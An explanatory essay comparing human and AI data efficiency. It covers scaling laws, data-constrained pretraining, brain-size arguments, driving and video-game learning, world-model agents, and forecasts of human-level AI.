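Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from about 100 to 150 trillion. The leading AI companies mostly keep the sizes of their models secret, but outsiders guess that the largest have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models.

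Counting each synapse as one parameter is a big assumption. A synapse resembles a weight, since it affects how strongly one neuron influences another and changes with learning. But a neuron may do much more than add up its inputs. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) found that it took a network of five to eight layers to reproduce a detailed simulation of one neuron. This could make each synapse worth many parameters. On the other hand, much of what the simulated neuron does may be useless for thinking. A full physical description of a transistor is complicated too, but a computer uses the transistor only as a switch. Some artificial networks also get more out of each parameter by applying the same edge detector across a whole picture, while the visual cortex needs a separate copy for each place.

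*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions some facts that fit badly with the idea that size explains everything. People can lose a hemisphere of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well, and differences in brain volume have only a small effect on intelligence. Large-brained animals also have long childhoods, which is puzzling if larger networks learn more from each example.

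### What infinite size would save

Patel's answer to the objection relies on a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance between the two. They tested the result by building a model called Chinchilla, and their formula now goes by that name:

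L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average error per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can always predict a writer's next word, such as whether it will be "stove" or "hob". A and B set how much error comes from limited size and limited data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly each part shrinks as N and D grow.

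The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
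| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, doubling the data shrinks the data term by 22%. The formula adds the two terms separately, so a bigger model can remove the size term but can't touch the data term. This limits how much data it can save:

1. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by a% and raises the data term by b%.
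2. At the best split, these two changes cancel out, so a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ.
3. An infinitely large model has no size term. To reach the same error with a smaller amount of data, D′, it needs B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ.
4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is about right. A merely brain-sized model would save less data. By the corrected formula, the best amount of data for a model with 5 trillion parameters is about 75 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range for leading models. A model with 100 trillion parameters could reach the same error with about 18 trillion tokens. That is about a quarter as many, but still 90,000 times as much language as Patel thinks a person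 takes in by adulthood.

The saving is larger if the original model was small for its data. Developers often train small models far past the best split because small models are cheaper to run. If D is m times the best amount for the model's size, the same steps give

D/D′ = (1 + (b/a) × mᵇ)^(1/b)

The next table applies the corrected formula to the models listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The last column shows how many times less data an infinitely large model would need to match each one.

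| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 23 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 170 |

A saving of 170 is much more than Patel allows for, but he says people are thousands to millions of times more efficient, and it would take a saving of 10,000 to get into that range. The corrected formula gives that figure only if m is about 8,000 (14,000 with the original constants). Since the best split is about 20 tokens per parameter, an m of 8,000 means 160,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.3 quadrillion tokens for a model the size of Llama 3 8B. The saving would be that large mainly because the small model used its data so inefficiently,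 and the infinitely large model would still need 130 billion tokens to match it, about 640 times a person's 200 million.

### Where the formula may fail

Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A model with 100 trillion parameters and a person's 200 million tokens would have one token for every 500,000 parameters, far fewer than in any of those runs. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main analysis because the formula fit them poorly. These runs had unusually high errors, which suggests ordinary training may do even worse with scarce data than the formula implies.

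Extrapolation is risky even without such an extreme imbalance. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for constants that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

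This is a good reason not to take 7.1 literally, but the constants would have to be very wrong for the size hypothesis to hold. If a and b are equal, the saving from the best split is 2^(1/b), which reaches 10,000 only when b falls to about 0.075. Doubling the data would then shrink the data term by just 5%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results hold under three ways of counting the original models' parameters.

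The formula's shape is more doubtful. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes its largest errors where size and data are most out of balance, because it assumes that the two don't affect each other. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the separate effects would predict. They proposed a different law:

L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula, but their best fits on two large sets of runs put k between 0.31 and 0.45. Two models have the same error under this law whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the derivation above still works with the new exponents. The saving from the best split is a factor of 2.6 to 8.6, depending on the runs, so allowing for the interaction doesn't make infinite size any more useful.

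A better objection to Patel's calculation is that it holds the prediction error fixed. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people are far better at most other things. If so, people have those other abilities without predicting text as well as a model trained on trillions of tokens. The formula shows that size alone can't replace most of the data a model needs to predict text well, but it can't show how much data a brain-sized model would need to reason like a person.

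### Getting more out of the same text

The formula also assumes that a model sees each token once and trains in the usual way. This made sense while text was plentiful. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) say in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. They asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person.

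The obvious approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text. After enough passes, though, a model starts to overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Large models have more room to memorise. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports that larger models overfit faster.

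Repeating only part of the text can be harmful too. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a tenth of the training tokens came from repeated documents. In the worst case, the largest model did no better than it could have done without repetition using two-thirds of the computation. Simply training a huge network on a small amount of text is therefore a poor plan.

Kim and colleagues largely fixed the overfitting with strong weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which makes it harder for the network to retain details that appear only once or twice. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger models were consistently better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as ordinary training would with 2.09 times as much data.

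The team then extrapolated to infinite size, which raised the saving only to 2.29. Their fitted curve for 200 million tokens was

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion, the second term is already down to about 0.035, so further growth could reduce the error by only about 1%. This is the most direct evidence against the size hypothesis, because it comes from a person-sized amount of text and a training method that suits large models. The curve rests on just four model sizes, however, and something unexpected could happen between 1.4 billion parameters and 100 trillion.

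Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better than enlarging one. The models in such an ensemble start from different random weights and are trained on the text in a different order, so they may learn different patterns. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each gave a saving of 3.75, and the team estimated a saving of 5.17 for infinitely many infinitely large models. The team also transferred most of the benefit to a single small model by training it on text that an ensemble had generated.

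Kim and colleagues got a larger gain in data efficiency when they applied similar methods to a model that had already had a normal pre-training. An ensemble of eight models given further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier team's settings averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement, but part of it came from better settings, which might also have helped the model trained on more data.

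Hiding some of the input is another way to discourage memorisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict each next token twice, once from the normal text and once with some earlier tokens masked. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that strong weight decay removed most of the advantage that diffusion models, the type that did well in BabyLM, had over ordinary ones.

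Other researchers create extra text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in their training text and trained a model to write one from the other. They then used it to write new documents on the same subjects. Training on 20 times as much real text improved question answering, and adding the new documents instead gave up to about 60% of that improvement.

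Artificial data can also help before a model sees any language, as with the procedural data discussed earlier. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee and colleagues first trained models on grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules. To predict the next state, a model had to work out the rule from earlier states. Starting with about 160 million tokens of this data made later training on text, code or mathematics converge 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and worked better than starting with ten times as much web text.

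Nobody has shown that these savings multiply when developers combine the methods, and most come from models with a few billion parameters at most. The methods also tend to require a lot of computation. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with 200 million tokens would train a 10-million-parameter model on one pass through the text. Kim and colleagues' five-model ensemble used roughly 10,000 times as much computation as that training run would. Brains may also do a lot of processing on little data, since a person can spend an evening thinking about one remark. But the measured savings are still tiny compared with a gap of a factor of tens of thousands or more.

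### Gwern's proposal for a giant model

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks that size could still be the answer if developers trained large models very differently. He argues that memorising too much gets in the way of abstraction. Ordinary training quickly finds a solution made of facts and shortcuts that work on most text, then keeps refining it. People forget nearly everything they read but are more likely to grasp the underlying rule.

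Gwern's main inspiration is grokking, which researchers discovered in small networks trained on simple arithmetic. Such a network first memorises its training problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, especially with weight decay, it can gradually switch to a method that also solves the new problems. Gwern suspects the network has to leave one good solution to find a better one far away, and that a much larger network offers more paths between them.

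He therefore proposes a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, trained for relatively few steps on about 100 million words. The text should be as varied as possible, with duplicates removed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, would repeatedly rise to a very high level and fall again. Each rise would "catapult" the network out of its current solution, and it would settle into a new one as the rate fell. He expects the model to look like a failure for most of its training and to remember few facts even at the end. But he thinks it should generalise as people do and be much harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes.

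The idea would explain several things, including why children go through stages and why people forget most of their early childhood. It also needs less computation than one might expect. One pass through 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10²² operations, so the estimated computation for Grok 4 would be enough for around 6,000 passes. Hardware is the bigger difficulty, since the weights alone would take up 200 terabytes, about 1,400 times as much as those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

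Kim and colleagues' results only partly support the proposal. They confirm that large models need unusually strong measures against memorisation when text is scarce, but they also show that the benefit of size levels off early. Gwern could reply that weight decay doesn't move a network far enough, and that prediction error is the wrong measure. Both replies could be right, but they make the proposal hard to refute, because if a giant model failed, supporters could always say that the model needed more training or a different schedule.

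Gwern suggests cheaper tests that would avoid some of this trouble. One is to train small language models on arithmetic with different learning-rate schedules and score them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, where memorised answers and rules of thumb fail. If he is right, the catapulted models should improve faster on those problems with more training, even while they do worse on easy ones. Researchers could then examine the network's internals to see whether it had learned a real method for arithmetic. He says there has been essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large ones, so for now the proposal is an interesting guess.

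## Driving, mathematics and code: inherited advantage or better learning?

If a bigger brain explains only a small part of why people need so little data, the rest probably comes from what they already know or from a better way of learning. Sutskever told Patel that the answer may depend on the skill. He thinks evolution has given people a great deal for seeing, hearing and moving. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but teaching one a new movement in the real world as quickly as a person learns it seems out of reach. He doubts that evolution did the same for mathematics and programming, and he based an argument on this:

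1. If a skill was useful to our ancestors for millions of years, evolution may explain why people learn it quickly.
2. People also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and from much less data than models need.
3. These skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.
4. People therefore probably have a better general method of learning.

The conclusion still leaves a role for evolution, since people would have inherited the learning method. Sutskever doubts that they inherited a complicated prior for each skill. He said he had opinions about how the method works but couldn't discuss them publicly. He also acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

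"Reliably" overstates how well people learn to code and do mathematics. *Failure Rates in Introductory Programming* (Bennedsen and Caspersen, 2019) found that about 28% of students fail their first university programming course. Mathematics also takes a lot of teaching. Four hours a week for 40 weeks a year is about 1,900 hours over twelve years of school, and many people still leave unable to do much algebra. But the students who succeed learn from far less data than a model does. Someone who reads 100 lines of code a day for four years sees about 150,000 lines, while Byrnes estimates 2 billion for a model. Patel pointed out that models are already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, so the argument is about how fast people learn, not how good they get.

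### Old brain systems and learnable notations

A theory from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene weakens the third premise, because it implies that most of the machinery behind a new skill can be old. In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), he and Laurent Cohen argued that new skills take over brain circuits that evolved for something similar. Readers of every script they considered use nearly the same small patch of visual cortex to recognise words. Reading is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for that patch to have evolved for it, but humans had already evolved a system for recognising objects by their outlines.

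Some evidence from mathematics supports this too. For *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians while they judged advanced mathematical statements. The mathematicians used brain regions that also respond to simple numbers, and made little use of language areas. But an inherited sense of number is limited. *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica et al., 2004) found that speakers of Mundurukú, which has no words for exact numbers above about five, could compare and add large quantities approximately but couldn't do exact sums with them.

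Programming fits the theory less well. *Comprehension of Computer Code Relies Primarily on Domain-General Executive Brain Regions* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2020) found that reading code mainly uses a network active in many kinds of difficult tasks. If people learn to program with a general-purpose network, that is closer to Sutskever's conclusion than to the idea that programming borrows a circuit from one ancient skill.

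Another reply is that people made these subjects easy for people to learn. In *Language as Shaped by the Brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) argued that languages have adapted to the brain more than the brain has to languages. Each generation learns its language from the last, so whatever children find hard to learn tends to disappear. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) reproduced this process in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*. They taught a volunteer made-up words for moving coloured shapes, tested them, and taught their answers to the next volunteer, and so on. Within ten rounds, the languages had become much easier to learn, though nobody was trying to improve them.

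Mathematical notation has changed in a similar way. A child who knows her times tables can multiply 47 by 29 on paper, but would struggle with XLVII and XXIX. Programming languages vary more. *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax* (Stefik and Siebert, 2013) found that beginners wrote code no more accurately in Perl or Java than in a language with randomly chosen keywords, but did better in Python and Ruby. This supports the idea that a good fit helps, although many people have still learned Java.

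This reply explains less about the content of mathematics, because facts such as which numbers are prime can't be changed to suit students. Models also benefit from some of the same fit. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues found that small GPT-2 models learned English more easily than versions with the words scrambled or rearranged by unnatural rules. Neither reply includes an estimate of how much data it would save, so Sutskever's conclusion remains plausible, but it doesn't follow just from the fact that the skills are new.

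### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Driving is a popular example of fast human learning. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and Sutskever said 10. Both figures are low. Britain's driving agency says that learners who pass have had, on average, 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. New drivers also still have a lot to learn. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers.

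In a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving system. If the average speeds were 20 and 30 miles an hour, that is about 10 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A teenager's apparent advantage in learning to drive depends on which hours are counted.

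| Hours counted for the teenager | Total | Waymo has driven | Tesla's customers have driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at the wheel | 20 | 500,000 times as much | 17 million times as much |
| Practice, plus an hour a day as a passenger | 5,900 | 1,700 times as much | 57,000 times as much |
| All waking hours up to age 16 | 90,000 | 110 times as much | 3,700 times as much |

Patel says the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life. That ratio fits Tesla, but Waymo's road driving is only about 100 times the teenager's data. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds 50 million hours.

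The companies' totals are a poor measure of what it takes to learn to drive, because much of that driving took place after the systems were already fairly good, and an hour on an empty motorway teaches them little. When Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, its cars had driven roughly 20 million miles on public roads. That is about a million hours, or eleven times a teenager's waking life. The companies are also aiming higher than a driving test, since a car with nobody at the wheel needs to be very reliable. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, points out that getting from 90% reliability to 99% and then 99.9% takes exponentially more data.

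Counting only the teenager's 20 hours would be just as wrong. Knoche describes them as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pre-training. Sutskever remembers being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. If he is right, the teenager's visual skills come from evolution or early childhood, not from driving lessons. He recognises that this makes driving a weak test of his argument, because sight and movement both evolved long ago.

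Sutskever also credits the value function, which lets teenagers immediately sense how badly they are driving and correct themselves without anyone scoring them. He considers it extremely robust in people, with a few exceptions such as addiction.

Knoche thinks the main handicap for self-driving systems is the size of the computer. The network that steers a Tesla has to run inside the car, where the current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, several thousand times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. A small network may need far more data to drive as well as a large one, and may never become reliable enough. But people can drive while holding a conversation, so driving probably doesn't need the whole brain. Knoche also notes that both companies already train their systems in simulators that learned from recorded driving,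 so a lack of simulators can't explain the handicap.

Byrnes accepted that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's whole training set. In his reply to Knoche, he proposed a comparison with equal data, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says no such algorithm that exists today would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because this would be so much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

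That last step is doubtful, since a company might avoid a method that produces a network too big for a car. Knoche raised this objection but agreed that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning models of the world that carry over to new tasks. He gave a 60% chance that a hugely scaled-up version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The network would need over 1,000 times as much memory as a Tesla has. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, so even this system would learn more slowly than the teenager, unless childhood counts as part of the teenager's learning time.

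### A video game without its usual cues

Measuring how much a person's earlier experience helps is difficult because nobody can take it away. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made some of it useless. In their game, a small figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The only instruction was to finish quickly using the arrow keys. The researchers then changed how things looked but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

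| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
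| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players, but less than two much more general assumptions did: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average is probably an underestimate if it covers only those who finished.

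Visual complexity alone might have slowed people down, so Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to a smaller game and tested a reinforcement learning agent that was rewarded for curiosity as well as for finishing. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player did not significantly change how long the agent took. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because the agent's network applied the same visual detectors everywhere on the screen, which builds in an assumption about similarity.

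The experiment is strong evidence that people owe much of their speed to prior knowledge, even in something as recent as a video game. But the knowledge it removed doesn't explain the whole gap. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects, while the agent needed about 4 million in both cases. At the same rate of roughly 3,000 key presses a minute, the 20 minutes people needed in the hardest version is 60,000 key presses, still far fewer than the agent needed in the simpler game. People still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves a character left and that games have goals, so the remaining difference could come from this knowledge or from better learning.

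It is also unclear how much of this knowledge people are born with. The researchers point out that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to sort things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise particular objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. The abilities that develop earlier also mattered most in the game. This order could come from evolution, or from children learning the most useful things first.

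Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, players assumed a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as much.

### Practising inside a learned model

Better learning methods can save a lot of data even when a network starts with random weights. One such method is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practise or plan with its predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a system that works roughly like this:

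1. It compresses the screen into a short list of numbers.
2. The world model predicts how these numbers will change after a given action, and what reward will follow.
3. Before each move, the system tries out several actions in the model, along with the moves that might come after them, and chooses the most promising.
4. It trains itself to make that choice without so much searching next time.
5. It also goes back over old experience with its improved model, so one real event can teach it something more than once.

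Wang and colleagues tested the system on 26 Atari games, giving it about two hours of play to learn each one. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human benchmark gets 1. The system's median score was 1.29 and its average was 2.43, though a few very high scores raised the average considerably. It still scored below the human benchmark in 11 of the 26 games.

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
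|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Crazy Climber | 10,781 | 35,829 | 112,363 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 |

In Freeway, the player must get a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person understands this almost immediately, but a system that has never reached the other side has no reward to learn from. Private Eye requires a long search for clues. People also won at Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, where the player must explore a maze. This pattern fits the results of Dubey and colleagues, since knowing what is worth trying helps in these games.

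Minecraft is a harder test because a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that a system called DreamerV3 mined one without human examples, within 100 million steps. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours of play, compared with 20 minutes for an experienced person.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and had the agent practise inside it. They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long real games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. Limited memory may be part of the problem, because the world model keeps track of only the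 last 9.6 seconds.

The comparison the researchers emphasise, with an older OpenAI agent, exaggerates what the world model contributed. Dreamer 4 did much better than that agent, which was trained on 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much. But an agent that only imitated the 2,541 hours of play also beat the OpenAI agent, probably because those recordings included the players' actual key presses, while the OpenAI agent's videos came with guesses. Gemma 3, a Google model pre-trained on text and images, is a fairer comparison because the researchers trained it to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, and Dreamer 4 did nearly three times as well. The Gemma experiment is also a rough, small version of the test Byrnes proposed, since Gemma had broad pre-training before it learned one new skill. It learned the skill poorly, though a larger model might do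 much better.

With the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, Dreamer 4's world model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of them. It could also predict many of these effects in two other Minecraft worlds that it had seen only in videos without key presses. Similarly, a teenager who has watched other people drive for years mainly has to learn what the pedals and the wheel do.

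Byrnes doubts that such systems have come much closer to learning as efficiently as people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest, he says, the 40 million would still matter for understanding how it learns. People can rehearse too, but not 40 million times, and someone replaying a conversation in their head isn't paying much attention to anything new. World models are therefore good evidence that a machine can learn from less real experience, but weaker evidence that it learns as people do.

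### Cheaper AI or more distant AI

Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think today's AI lacks a fundamental part of human learning. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need very little computing power once somebody discovers how to build it. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough, even for training from scratch. This fits his view that the genome supplies a short learning algorithm and the cortex learns the rest.

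He told Knoche that people's efficient use of data is only a small part of his reason for expecting cheap AI. The main part is his estimate of what the brain computes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a good gaming card. Processing speed could be a bigger problem. Such a card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would take over 300 years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that Cotra assumed for a human lifetime. At the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, a lifetime's computation would take about three years. Byrnes's guess therefore depends on either a low estimate of the brain's computation or an algorithm more efficient than the brain.

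Bouchard thinks the same missing ability puts human-level AI far in the future. One example in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games, or 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes per game. It then reached the top level by playing against itself for 60,000 years by Bouchard's figure, or 13,300 by Knoche's. Bouchard argues that making such systems bigger won't fix their inefficiency and that nobody can predict when researchers will find something better. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000.

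Byrnes said he didn't find the two positions contradictory, and he is right, because an algorithm could be decades away and still run on a gaming card. But if nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, it is hard to justify odds as extreme as one in 1,000 that it will come within seven years. Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on learning from little data, which is difficult to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people.

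Knoche rejects both inferences because he thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. Researchers compare adults with networks that start from random weights, and large brains with small networks that have to fit in a car. He expects known methods, including world models, richer rewards and training repeatedly on the same data, to close most of the remaining gap. Since researchers already roughly understand these methods, he sees no reason to think AI is missing a major ingredient. But most of the methods save data by using more computation, so he doubts that a gaming card will come within a factor of 1,000 of the computing power training needs.

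His explanation works well for driving and Atari games, where the machine starts with much less than the person. It works less well for Patel's complaint that teaching a trained model one more skill takes so many experts. As Knoche says, companies have had little reason to economise while data was plentiful, but those experts are expensive, so companies already have a reason to use fewer of them. He also acknowledges that nobody has built a world model broad enough for everything a language model does. The Atari and Minecraft results make it reasonable to expect further savings, but those results come from worlds with a few fixed rules, where a learned model can be right about nearly everything that matters.
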